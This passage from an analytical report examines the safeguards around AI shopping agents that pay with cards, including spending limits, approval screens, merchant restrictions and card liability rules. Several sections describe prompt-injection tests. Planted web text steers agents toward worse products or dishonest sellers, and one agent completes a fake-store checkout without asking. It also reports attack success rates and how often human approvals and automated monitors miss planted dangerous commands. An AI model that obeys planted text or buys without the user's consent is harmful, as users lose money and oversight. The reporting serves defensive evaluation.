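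The risk is smaller at an ordinary online shop that shows everyone the same price. A sensible agent would also send the decline threshold only to Visa, not to the seller. Hiding the rest of the request would be harder, since an agent needs to know something about its user to choose well. Alavi and Nozari suggest routing requests through an anonymous intermediary or rotating customer profiles, but both would make the agent's choices less tailored to the user.

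### The reply that card users already accept some risk

Defenders of spending limits can accept all of this and still argue that agents are worth using. People already carry cards that a thief could use for thousands of dollars, and they sometimes buy the wrong thing themselves. If a limit caps the loss and the user can dispute a bad charge, the time saved may be worth an occasional poor choice.

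A spending limit contains the loss well when the limit is small. Suppose an agent spends its full $50 monthly limit on cleaning supplies and overpays by 20% each time, a pessimistic assumption close to the effect of the authority claim on GPT-4o. Without the overpayment, the same goods would have cost $41.67, so the user loses $8.33. If the agent makes five purchases and saves ten minutes on each, the user pays $10 for every hour saved. Many people would accept that, and even if the agent wasted the whole budget, they would lose only $50 that month.

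With a limit of $2,000 a month, overpaying by the same 20% costs $333. If the agent makes ten purchases and again saves ten minutes on each, the user pays $200 for every hour saved. Few people would knowingly agree to that, and a single bad month could cost $2,000. This comparison somewhat understates the agent's value, because it may save more time on a complicated purchase and the user might have overpaid without it too. But as prices rise, the loss from overpaying usually grows faster than the time saved.

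The comparison with card theft also has limits. Theft is rare, and cardholders can report charges they never made. An agent's tendency to favor products in the first row of a page may affect every purchase, and a user who receives overpriced headphones in good condition has little to dispute. Most users would never notice the loss, because their card statement shows what they paid but not what the same product cost elsewhere.

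A large monthly budget therefore makes more sense with a low approval threshold, such as $2,000 a month with a threshold of $100. The agent could then buy groceries without asking, and the user would compare prices before approving a $1,500 laptop, where overpaying by 20% would cost $300.

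## Do people catch bad purchases when asked to approve them?

A $100 approval threshold protects the laptop buyer only if they read the screen before approving with their fingerprint. The same is true of ChatGPT Wallet, where the user approves every purchase. The screen may omit the detail that would reveal a bad purchase, or the user may overlook that detail when it is shown.

OpenAI has given no figures on how often wallet users reject a cart. The evidence has to come from other groups, such as European customers, who have confirmed their identity for card payments for years, and users of coding agents, who approve far more requests than shoppers do.

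### What the approval screen shows and leaves out

According to the launch reports, the screen shows the items, the total and the card, which is enough for the user to spot a wrong item or a total far over budget. A purchase the user never requested, like the eggs that Operator bought, should be the easiest to catch, because any approval request would be a surprise.

The user has to compare the cart with what they remember asking for. This works well when the original request was recent and specific. Someone who asks for headphones on Monday and is asked to approve the cart during a meeting on Thursday may remember the budget but forget that they wanted a microphone.

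Other problems are invisible on such a screen, however carefully the user reads it:

| Problem | What the user would need to see | Do the launch reports mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | The product's name and model | Yes, as part of the items |
| Total over budget | The full price | Yes |
| Purchase the user never requested | Any approval request | Yes |
| Same headphones for $20 less elsewhere | The offers the agent passed over | No |
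| $0 trial that renews at $99 | The renewal price and date | No |
| Seller chosen for a poor reason | The seller's name and the agent's reason | No |

OpenAI's screen may show more than the reports describe. The user can presumably ask the agent why it chose a product, but few people will question a cart that looks fine.

The agent's reason for choosing a seller can matter even when nobody has acted dishonestly. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in 2025, it said that products sold through the feature got no preferential ranking. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered whether each had Instant Checkout enabled, along with price, quality and availability, according to Search Engine Land. It could therefore have chosen a slightly more expensive shop because that shop had Instant Checkout. Many customers may have been happy with that choice, but they couldn't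 have learned the reason for it from the item and the total.

The approval screen also does little to help users catch the poor choices that agents made in the shopping experiments, unless it shows the agent's second choice, such as "$140 here, or $70 from another shop". But a longer screen takes longer to read, and the user would have to trust the agent to compare the options fairly.

### What the fingerprint check prevents

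There is better evidence for the security check than for the approval screen. European law requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, so customers must prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with their phone and a fingerprint. Approving a purchase in ChatGPT Wallet is a similar experience.

Card payments with strong authentication were generally less prone to fraud than those without it between 2022 and 2024, according to a joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025). Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require strong authentication and sellers often skip it. Payments to recipients there made up 30% of fraudulent card payments by value in 2024, according to PwC Legal.

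The factor of 17 probably overstates the effect of authentication. Payments to sellers on other continents differ in many ways from payments to a local supermarket, and some of those sellers would attract more fraud whatever checks they used. Card fraud also kept growing with authentication in place. The EBA reports that losses on cards from the region rose 29% in 2024, while the law firm A&O Shearman puts the growth in fraudulent card payments at only 4%. The regulators' conclusion that authentication has helped reduce card fraud is still plausible, because a stolen card number is much less useful to a thief who also needs the owner's phone and fingerprint.

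The benefit was less clear for credit transfers, in which customers send money straight from their bank account. Criminals have learned to persuade the account holder to make the payment. Such scams accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, up sharply from 2023, according to Payment Expert (2025). Customers bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion in losses, mainly because of these scams.

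In these scams, the authentication worked as designed. The customer approved the payment on their own phone, but the money went to a criminal. PYMNTS's *Scams Capture 22.4% of Fraud Dollars as Banks Adjust Defenses* (2026) recommends that banks look more closely at payments made with a valid login or a customer's approval.

A fingerprint therefore shows who approved a purchase, but not whether they understood it. The European figures are good evidence that ChatGPT Wallet's check will stop a thief, but much weaker evidence that it will stop a user from approving the wrong headphones.

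Scam victims are an extreme case because a criminal is working hard to deceive them, whereas a shopping agent is normally meant to help. But users have less reason to suspect their own agent than a stranger on the phone, so if something has misled the agent, they may well accept what it tells them.

### How closely people read an agent's requests

Coding agents provide more direct evidence about attention. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, was built to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

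Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. Any rejection rate OpenAI published for the wallet would be similarly ambiguous. A 2% rejection rate could mean that 2% of carts were wrong and users caught them all, or that 20% were wrong and users caught one in ten.

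To separate the two, someone has to plant mistakes and count how many people notice. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers using Claude Code in a study environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

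143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with habituation, in which people who have approved dozens of harmless requests come to expect that the next one is harmless too.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The comparison with shopping is also imperfect, for reasons that point in both directions:

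- **Stakes.** The testers were not risking their own code or money. A shopper who is about to pay $129 has more reason to look.
- **Frequency.** The decline came within a single session. A household that approves 20 purchases a month would never see 50 requests in one sitting, though a coding agent buying computing power might send that many.
- **Difficulty.** A dangerous command can be hard to recognize for someone who skims technical text, whereas almost anyone can tell headphones from a speaker. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous. A bad purchase may look perfectly ordinary.

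Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Not all of those rejections are caught mistakes, since some users probably changed their minds or wanted something better. Still, people evidently engage more with a meaningful choice than with a technical detail. A cart with a product and a price is more like a plan than a shell command, so shoppers may give it more attention, though this may fade when they approve the same pet food repeatedly.

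Frequent requests also lead people to grant more permission than they need to. In Claude Code, 62% of users have turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Wallet users cannot skip approvals this way yet. Once OpenAI offers standing limits, a user tired of approving $12 orders might set a $1,000 limit to stop the requests, which would let the agent spend far more than those orders required.

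### How planted text can affect the approval screen

Approval is also supposed to protect users from prompt injection, in which an agent treats text planted in a page or message as an instruction. The planted text can't supply a fingerprint, but it can influence everything the agent does before asking for one, so how well approval works depends on what the text has changed.

| What the planted text changes | What the user sees | Chance of noticing |
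|---|---|---|
| The contents of the cart | An item they didn't ask for | Good, if they read the list |
| The choice among similar products | A suitable product within budget | Poor |
| The agent's explanation | A convincing reason to buy | Poor, unless they check it elsewhere |
| The total, if the agent supplies it | A lower price than the shop will charge | None before paying |

Suppose the agent would normally choose the $129 headphones, but text planted on a web page leads it to choose a worse pair for $149. The approval screen accurately shows wireless headphones for $149. The user asked for wireless headphones under $150, so they approve the purchase, even though the person who planted the text determined which pair the agent chose.

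A token capped at the approved amount would stop the false total in the last row but not the $149 pair, because the $149 charge matches the approved amount.

### Tests of Google's payment protocol

Researchers have examined this weakness in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a Google system that lets shopping agents authorize and make payments for users. AP2 relies on mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what a user has allowed.

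*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested the version of AP2 in which the user is present for the purchase, which makes it the closer comparison with ChatGPT Wallet. The researchers built a system of four agents and attacked it with prompt injection. One agent talked to the user and coordinated the purchase, one supplied the merchant's products and prices, one processed the merchant's payments, and one managed the user's credentials. The paper's central argument is that mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that produces the mandate, so a manipulated agent can arrange a valid purchase that the user didn't intend.

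Google has since revised the protocol. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) analyzes version 0.2, which fixes some of the problems earlier researchers had found. Those problems included prompt injection and replay attacks, in which an attacker reuses a once-valid message. The new version also adds features that create new risks. The mandates still don't protect messages between agents or the agents' calls to outside tools, both of which can shape a purchase before anyone authorizes it.

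Aviv built a testbed covering five ways of setting up AP2 because no complete public deployment was available. Five demonstrations on the testbed covered all eight threats that the analysis rated as high-risk, along with ways to reduce them. Aviv concludes, as does *Whispers of Wealth*, that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated the earlier steps.

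A testbed demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work against a live service with other defenses. The launch reports also don't connect ChatGPT Wallet with AP2, but in both, the agent chooses first and the user's approval then creates a record. The title of another paper on AP2, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), describes the limit of such a record, which can show that the user agreed to buy the $149 headphones but not why the agent offered them.

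### How well OpenAI's agents resist planted text

OpenAI describes the wallet's safety mainly by what an agent cannot do, such as see the card details or pay without a security check. These protections work even when planted text has fooled the agent, but they don't show how often that happens. Neither Constantin nor Pogorelec reports a figure from OpenAI for how often this happens with dots.

OpenAI's competitor Anthropic commissioned the closest published test of an OpenAI agent. The firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each, against coding agents that could also use a web browser, including OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

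| Agent and setting | Successful attacks out of 720 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with full access | 137 | 19.03% |
| Codex with Auto-review, an automated check | 42 | 5.83% |
| Claude Code with auto mode, each of three models | 0 | 0% |

The automated check cut successful attacks on Codex by more than two-thirds. OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks than on tasks where tools returned plain text, which matters for shopping because an agent has to visit shops' websites.

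These rates apply only to web pages that contain an attack. Most pages don't, so the rates are not the chance that an ordinary purchase goes wrong. Trajectory Labs also used its own connection to the browser, without the safeguards in OpenAI's. The test used the versions available in July 2026, four months before the wallet launched, and OpenAI updated Auto-review soon afterwards. Dots may therefore do considerably better. Claude Code could still fail despite its rates of zero, because the test used a fixed set of attacks designed against an older Claude model, and attackers can adapt to a defense once they know it.

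Approval remains useful as long as some attacks get through, although its value depends on the attack. Users may reject a cart with an unwanted $900 television in it, but they will rarely reject a slightly worse pair of headphones.

### Approving everything or only unusual purchases

If people have limited attention, it may be better to focus it on the purchases that could cost them most. In a made-up example where this helps, a household's agent makes 240 purchases a year, 24 of them over $100. Twelve of the 240 are mistakes: ten waste $20 each and two waste $200 each, for a total of $600. The two $200 mistakes are among the 24 large purchases.

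The table borrows the 17% and 5% rates from Anthropic's study, though shoppers may do better or worse than its testers.

| Rule | Approvals a year | Share of mistakes caught | Average loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything, with tired attention | 240 | 5% of all | $30 |
| Approve only purchases above $100, with fresh attention | 24 | 17% of large ones | $68 |
| Approve everything, with fresh attention | 240 | 17% of all | $102 |

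If frequent requests tire the user, asking less often prevents more than twice as much loss as asking every time. Asking every time is better if the user stays attentive. The two approaches break even when a user who is asked every time catches about 11% of bad purchases, because 11.3% of $600 is $68, the loss that asking less often prevents. If the user stays fully attentive, the additional 216 approvals prevent another $34 in losses. They take 54 minutes at 15 seconds each, so the user saves about $38 per hour spent checking small orders.

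Even the best of these rules leaves almost $500 of the $600 loss. A shopper who notices half of the large mistakes would save $200 from just 24 approvals, so improving the approval screen for a few important purchases could prevent more of the loss than adding approvals for minor ones.

A serious argument against exempting small purchases from approval is that dishonest people will learn the threshold. Europe already exempts some payments from strong authentication. Low-value contactless payments made up 79% of card transactions without it in 2024, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe’s €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*. Most of those were surely honest, but the magazine reports that criminals exploit this exemption. They also coerce victims to exploit the exemption for "trusted beneficiaries", payees that a customer has marked as safe. With a $50 approval threshold, no human would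 review a $49 purchase prompted by planted text. A low monthly cap on unapproved purchases would limit the losses.

A purchase can also be unusual for reasons other than price, such as being a free trial or a first order from an unfamiliar shop. But someone has to recognize these purchases as unusual, and an agent misled by planted text judges this poorly.

In Claude Code, Anthropic gives this job to a separate automated check, which lets routine actions through and blocks risky ones. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. In the study with planted commands, this check blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The human testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Requiring commands to pass both would therefore have added very little protection, raising the total blocked to 943, or 89.6%.

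A similar check for purchases could compare the cart with the user's original request, their past orders and the seller's history, and ask for approval only when something didn't fit. It would have to depend more on the individual user than a check on computer commands does, because deleting a database is dangerous for almost everyone, but a $149 pair of headphones can be a good purchase for one user and a bad one for another. It could also miss attacks. In tests with the AI safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic's check missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to their live systems.

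Asking users to approve every purchase is reasonable while most of them make few enough purchases to stay attentive. Before OpenAI asks less often, it needs to know how many mistakes users catch. It could test this as Anthropic did, by showing volunteers carts with deliberate errors and no real charge. The test would be most useful if it included overpriced headphones as well as unwanted televisions, because a cart can match the request and still be a bad purchase.

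## Do merchant restrictions keep agents away from bad sellers?

A fake shop can advertise the headphones a user asked for at a good price. Because the cart matches the request, the user may approve the payment even after reading the approval screen carefully. A merchant restriction could prevent this without relying on the user to recognize the fraud, but only if it separates bad sellers from good ones.

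### Four meanings of "approved retailers"

In June, Global News reported that the agent could use customers' cards only at approved retailers, while the television station WCCB Charlotte used the phrase "approved merchants". Either phrase could describe four different arrangements.

| Possible meaning | Who decides | Status for purchases in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Shops that the user names | The user | Visa's guide has an optional "preferred merchant" field; the wallet has no announced list |
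| Kinds of business that the user permits | The user | Visa described this in June; the wallet doesn't offer it yet |
| Sellers that OpenAI or Visa has enrolled | OpenAI or Visa | Instant Checkout worked this way; the wallet doesn't |
| Any seller that accepts the card | The seller and its bank | This is closest to how the wallet works |

There is little evidence of a list of named shops. The sample instruction in Visa's developer guide leaves the preferred merchant field blank, although the free-text recap reads "Authorize payment to Best Buy". The guide also omits the preferred merchant from the fields that an agent can use to update an instruction, so an agent may have to file a new instruction if its user changes their mind about the shop.

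The best evidence on categories is Visa's June page, where Visa promises "merchant category restrictions" that the user defines. OpenAI later referred to "purchase categories", which may or may not mean the same thing.

OpenAI began enrolling merchants earlier. According to Forrester's *A Holiday Season Gift-Wrapped In Agentic Commerce*, merchants had to register, let OpenAI's crawlers read their sites and submit a full product feed for validation. They could then choose whether ChatGPT could show each product in search and whether customers could buy it there. A software vendor's guide, eesel AI's *OpenAI Agentic Commerce Protocol* (2026), reports that OpenAI still accepted product feeds only from approved partners in September 2026.

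Sellers don't have to enroll, because the wallet works with their existing checkouts. This nearly matches The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay at any Visa merchant*, but sellers can still refuse agents, as Amazon and United do.

Users can't easily add their own restrictions, either. Some card services offer virtual cards that work at only one shop, which could limit where an agent buys. But the wallet accepts only credit cards and rejects debit and virtual cards, according to *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's launch material on a Korean developer forum.

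### How a category restriction blocks a charge

Visa hasn't published the rules it would apply to a consumer's agent, but it has published those for its business service, B2B Payment Controls. With one of those rules on a card, a purchase of the $129 headphones would go like this:

1. **The bank assigns a code.** When the shop opens an account to accept cards, its bank, or a payment company working with the bank, chooses the merchant category code that best fits the shop's main business. Electronics shops get 5732.
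2. **The code goes out with the charge.** The agent checks out, and the shop's bank sends the authorization request. Besides the amount, the request has separate fields for the category code and for an ID that identifies the shop.
3. **Visa compares the code with the rule.** If the rule allows only 5732, the charge continues to the issuer.
4. **Other codes fail.** A department store has the code 5311, so Visa would decline the same headphones at the same price there.

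Neither the seller nor the agent chooses the merchant category code at checkout, so an agent that has misread its instructions can't relabel a casino as an electronics shop.

Visa lists several rules for business cards that restrict where a cardholder can shop. The settings in the last column are examples.

| Rule code | Effect | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| ELEC | Blocks electronics merchants | A card meant only for food |
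| MCCB | Blocks ranges of category codes | Block 7995, the code for betting |
| MCCX | Allows listed ranges of category codes | Allow only 5732 |
| CAID | Allows only sellers with listed IDs | Allow three familiar shops |
| CAIDB | Blocks sellers with listed IDs | Block a shop that never delivered |
| XBR | Blocks cross-border transactions | Keep an agent to domestic sellers |

These rules belong to a different product from the one in the OpenAI deal, but they show that Visa's network can limit purchases to named shops or permitted categories, two of the four meanings of "merchant restrictions", when a company asks it to.

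These restrictions would need some work before a household could use them. CAID requires the ID that the shop's bank uses, such as "985468212" in Visa's sample, and few customers know that number for their favorite shop. A chain may have several IDs, and a shop that changes its payment provider may get a new one, so someone would have to keep the list up to date. Visa's labels are also confusing. Visa gives both the MISC and QSR rules the name "Block fast food merchants", and it describes the CLOTH rule as blocking general retail. These are probably documentation errors, but a user who picked a rule by its label could block the wrong shops.

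### What the codes miss

A category code describes the business, so it works best when the business sells one kind of thing. For example, Highnote, a platform for companies that issue cards, documents fleet cards for company drivers, which category codes can restrict to fuel and maintenance. Most of what a driver can buy from those sellers is what the employer intended to pay for, although the driver could also buy snacks.

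Household shopping is harder to restrict by type of shop, because people buy headphones from electronics chains, department stores and online marketplaces. The table compares a rule that allows only electronics shops with one that allows three named sellers: an electronics chain, a department store and a marketplace. It assumes each rule works as intended.

| Attempted purchase | Only electronics shops | Only the three named sellers |
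|---|---|---|
| Headphones from a good independent electronics shop | Passes | Blocked |
| Headphones from the named department store | Blocked | Passes |
| $129 gift card from the named electronics chain | Passes | Passes |
| Counterfeit headphones from an outside seller on the named marketplace | Blocked | Passes |
| Headphones that never arrive, from a fake electronics shop | Passes | Blocked |

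The category rule blocks an honest department store but allows the fake shop. It stops the counterfeit only by blocking the whole marketplace. The named list is better at stopping the fake shop, but it fails on the marketplace, where thousands of sellers the user has never heard of share one familiar name and often one ID.

Gift cards get around both rules because they turn an allowed purchase into money for something else. Thieves also like them because they are easy to resell. ChatGPT can already help users buy them through a connection to the gift card seller Bitrefill, whose *Use with ChatGPT* guide gives "Buy a $50 Steam gift card" as a sample request. That connection is separate from the wallet, and the user confirms each action. But an agent with standing permission to shop at an electronics chain could buy the same kind of card there under the store's usual category code.

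A restriction on goods would require a list of what is in the cart, which card payments can carry. Payroc's *Enhanced data*, a guide for merchants, describes programs that offer sellers lower fees for adding details of each item to business and government payments. Ordinary consumer purchases rarely include these details, and when sellers do supply them, they generally arrive with the settlement records, after the issuer has approved the charge. An employer could use them to find a gift card on last month's statement, but not to block the purchase.

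More seriously, a dishonest shop can have an accurate code. If it claims to sell electronics and its bank believes it, it gets the code 5732, the same as an honest competitor. Some fraudsters also route charges through another company's account, so the code is for a business the customer never visited.

Visa can apply its rule only when a charge arrives, and by then the agent has given the shop the user's name, address and payment token. A fake shop set up to collect personal details might never submit a charge, in which case the rule would not apply.

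### Tests of agents in dishonest shops

Without merchant restrictions, an agent might recognize a fake shop, but not reliably. For *Scamlexity* (August 2025), the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart store and told Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy an Apple Watch there. In several runs, Comet put the watch in the cart, filled in the saved address and card details and completed the checkout without asking for confirmation. In others, it detected something suspicious and refused, or asked the user to finish the purchase.

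The store contained no hidden instructions. Comet treated a convincing page as a real shop, as many people would. Guardio didn't measure how often an agent would reach such a store on its own, so the test doesn't show how risky an ordinary purchase is. It does show that the same agent could catch the fraud on one attempt and miss it on another.

In a later experiment in Microsoft's simulated marketplace, Bansal and colleagues had some businesses use fake credentials, false claims about competitors or planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these, while GPT-4o sent all its payments to the dishonest businesses when they used planted instructions. Trajectory Labs also used planted text in its July 2026 tests of Codex and Claude Code. Neither experiment repeated Guardio's simpler setup, so there is little evidence on how today's agents would treat a well-made fake store without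 planted text.

ChatGPT Wallet would have held the purchase for the user's approval and hidden the real card number from the shop. But if the agent takes the seller's name from the shop's page, the approval screen might show "Walmart", and the user would have good reason to approve. Showing the web address would be more useful, because a fake shop can copy the real shop's logo but not its domain.

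### Who checks the sellers

Sellers that accept Visa are a narrower group than everyone with a website. A shop needs an account with a bank or payment company before it can charge a card, and card network rules require those companies to examine the businesses they sign up. They typically check who owns the business, what it sells and whether another bank has dropped it for fraud. These checks keep out some criminals but are less effective against one with a registered company, a plausible website and no history. Payment companies that compete to sign up small shops within minutes also have limited time to examine them.

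Visa also tracks fraud reports and disputes after purchases, through its Acquirer Monitoring Program. It compares their number with the number of transactions, and can charge fees to the banks of sellers with too many. From April 2026, the thresholds for US sellers are a ratio of 1.5% and at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month.

A small fake shop can stay below the minimum count, though the minimum makes sense for a program aimed at large problems. If a shop takes 1,000 orders for $129 headphones and delivers none, it collects $129,000. Even if every customer disputes the charge in the same month, the 1,000 disputes fall short of the 1,500 minimum. Most customers would also wait a week or two for the parcel before complaining, which gives the owner time to close the shop. The seller's bank may act much sooner, since it could have to cover the refunds. Visa's separate monitoring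 of individual transactions may also catch the shop, though Visa describes that monitoring only in general terms.

The fraud-screening companies that Constantin lists as OpenAI's partners protect sellers from bad buyers, so they don't keep agents away from bad sellers.

### OpenAI's rules for products and merchants

OpenAI's own *Commerce policies* (2026), updated on 29 September, bans products including weapons, alcohol, tobacco, prescription drugs, supplements, counterfeits, recalled goods and cryptocurrency. It also bans merchants from impersonating another business, faking reviews or hiding fees. A fake Walmart would clearly break these rules. OpenAI can remove any listing or merchant for any reason.

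It is much less clear whether the rules apply to wallet purchases. The policy, which OpenAI updated six weeks before the wallet launched, doesn't mention the wallet. It sets standards for "product listings and merchant participation" in OpenAI's shopping experiences. Those standards plainly cover a shop that submitted a product feed, and OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service* separately require such sellers to follow the list of prohibited products. But a shop that an agent found on the open web has submitted nothing to OpenAI and may not know the policy exists.

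An earlier version of OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026), dated 11 May on a preview address, was broader. It applied to "all commerce surfaces", including linked web pages, and covered products whose sale OpenAI's commerce features "facilitated". That wording fits an agent paying at an outside shop rather well. The September text drops both phrases. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the edit, and it could argue that the wallet is itself a shopping experience, but the published policy doesn't settle whether it covers these purchases.

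OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) certainly apply, since they cover all its services. They forbid fraud and the use of an agent for illicit goods or real-money gambling. But they bind only people who use OpenAI's services, so they don't cover a thief who runs a fake shop without using those services. The strongest penalty OpenAI can impose under these policies is account suspension, which has no effect on a seller without an account.

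OpenAI could still enforce the product list by having the agent refuse to buy banned items from any seller. That would work for whisky, because an agent can read a label, but less well for counterfeits, which sellers label as the real thing. The list also bans in-game currency but doesn't name gift cards, and a customer could use the Steam card in Bitrefill's example to buy that currency.

### The price of a short list

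Of the four arrangements, a short list of named shops protects users best against fake stores, because a new shop is blocked until someone adds it. The list also makes the agent less useful, since much of an agent's value comes from searching shops the user wouldn't have checked.

Suppose the shops on a user's list charge $129 for the headphones and an unfamiliar shop charges $119. If the unfamiliar shop is fake and the user never recovers the money, they lose $119 and still have to buy the headphones for $129. The $10 saving is worth the risk only if the chance of fraud is below 10/129, or about 8%. Most shops that take cards are surely safer than that, so on these numbers the list costs more than it saves.

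An agent told to find the lowest price is more likely to choose a fake shop than an agent that picks at random, because a shop that never intends to ship anything can advertise any price. If 99 honest shops sell the headphones for $119 or more and one fake shop advertises them for $89, the agent looking for the lowest price will choose the fake shop every time. Spending limits and approval thresholds don't help here, because they are triggered by high prices and the fake shop's price is low. For a user who mostly asks for the cheapest offer, the list may be well worth $10.

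How much a merchant list limits a shopper also depends on the purchase. A household that reorders pet food and printer ink from the same two shops loses almost nothing by restricting the agent to them. Someone looking for a discontinued dishwasher part needs the agent to search everywhere, so a list of familiar shops would make it useless. A list can also fail because the shops people trust most may not allow agents; an agent restricted to Amazon, for example, can't buy anything.

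A merchant list that OpenAI controls, like the one in Instant Checkout, has to suit both the person buying pet food and the person buying the dishwasher part, while a list that each user controls only has to suit that user.

A list that grows with use would reduce the burden. The agent could buy freely from shops that had delivered to the user before, but would have to ask before a first order anywhere else, showing the shop's web address and how its price compares with other offers. The user would then get few approval requests, for the purchases most likely to involve a fake shop. Visa's network could hold the list and check the shop's ID, so that the agent couldn't add a seller by itself. On a marketplace, the agent would have to ask before buying from each new seller, but the shop's ID in the authorization request may not be detailed enough to identify the seller.

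## Who pays when a permitted purchase was not wanted?

If an unwanted purchase gets past the spending limit, the approval screen and any merchant restriction, the user, the seller, a bank or OpenAI has to pay for it. Visa and OpenAI expect existing rules to determine who pays. Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that in a dispute Visa would ask the familiar questions of whether the consumer intended to make the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. OpenAI says the wallet preserves a card's existing "protections for eligible disputes".

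Those protections are good when a thief uses the card or a seller fails to deliver. They are much weaker when the user allowed the purchase and the seller delivered exactly what the agent ordered, but the user wanted something else. For problems between an honest customer and an honest seller, Forestell said Visa was changing its tokens and the data it collects "to make sure that problem doesn't happen", which leaves open who pays if it does.

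### Credit cards

ChatGPT Wallet accepts only credit cards, so the main federal rules for its purchases are in Regulation Z. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the regulation with an official commentary. Under CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a charge is unauthorized only if it meets two conditions:

- Someone other than the cardholder made it without "actual, implied, or apparent authority".
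- The cardholder received no benefit from it.

Actual authority is permission the cardholder gave, and implied authority is whatever reasonably follows from that permission. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct leads others to believe there was permission, even if there wasn't.

The cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized charges. They owe nothing if a stranger orders online using only the number and other details on the card, because the issuer has no way to identify who used the card.

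The cap does not apply when the cardholder gave someone else the card. If a family member or coworker has permission to use it and spends more than the cardholder allowed, the cardholder owes the full amount. The cardholder remains liable for that person's charges until the cardholder tells the issuer that the person may no longer use the card.

Regulation Z leaves it to state and other applicable law to determine whether someone had authority to use a card. In a 2004 case published by FindLaw, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. cited a 1991 ruling that courts rely mainly on the law of agency, which covers when one person's acts bind another. In the 1991 case, a company had let a pilot use its card to buy fuel for certain flights. The pilot also bought fuel for other flights, and the company had to pay. A user whose AI agent overspends is in a similar position, although the agent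 is not a person.

Regulation Z also covers some disputes with sellers. According to CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, a billing error includes a charge for goods that the consumer did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The wrong item, the wrong quantity and late delivery all qualify. The consumer has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to send the issuer a written notice, and doesn't have to contact the seller first. They can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. The issuer must finish its investigation within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days.

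Companies can get less protection. The $50 cap also covers business cards, but if an issuer supplies ten or more cards for an organization's employees, the issuer and the organization can agree on different terms. A company whose coding agent buys computing power overnight should check its card agreement before relying on the cap.

### Debit cards

Regulation E, which governs debit cards, doesn't apply to the wallet's present purchases. It would matter if OpenAI later accepted debit cards, and it already matters for other agents that use them. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the user's maximum loss from a lost or stolen card depends on how quickly they report it.

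| When the user notifies the bank | Most the user can owe |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the statement | $500 |
| After those 60 days | No cap on further charges that earlier notice would have prevented |

How much a consumer owes for unauthorized charges can depend on their order as well as their size. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives examples in which a consumer learns on Monday that a thief has their debit card but doesn't tell the bank until Friday. If the thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the consumer can owe $500. If the thief spends $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the consumer owes at most $150, because only the $100 charge came after the two-day reporting deadline.

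Under the CFPB commentary, carelessness, such as writing a PIN on the card, does not raise these caps. But a consumer who gives someone the card and permission to use it is "fully liable" if that person exceeds their authority, according to CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*.

### Visa's zero-liability policy and dispute categories

Visa's zero-liability policy goes further than either regulation and removes the remaining $50 or $500 for most unauthorized charges. Its exceptions include some commercial cards and anonymous prepaid cards. Benton notes that if a bank writes the network's policy into its account agreement, it can't charge the customer more than the policy allows.

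The policy still covers only unauthorized charges, so a user can't rely on it to refuse to pay for a purchase they permitted. Visa has other rules for problems with a sale. It sorts disputes into four categories, and the table shows how each applies to an agent's purchase.

| Category | What it covers | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The cardholder did not authorize or take part in the purchase | A thief uses the victim's agent to buy a camera |
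| Authorization | The seller charged the card without valid approval from the issuer | A shop pushes through a charge that the issuer declined |
| Processing errors | The seller charged the wrong amount, charged twice or made a similar mistake | A shop charges $161.60 for a $141.60 order |
| Consumer disputes | Goods did not arrive, were defective or did not match the description, or the seller withheld a refund it owed | The headphones never arrive |

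None of the four categories clearly covers an order that was placed by mistake but filled correctly by the shop. Visa does not appear to have announced a new category for agents in 2026, which is consistent with Forestell's promise to keep essentially the same rules. According to Axios, Visa would handle chargebacks and refunds under the June plan, so many complaints about purchases on Visa cards are likely to be decided under these categories.

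### A thief takes over the account

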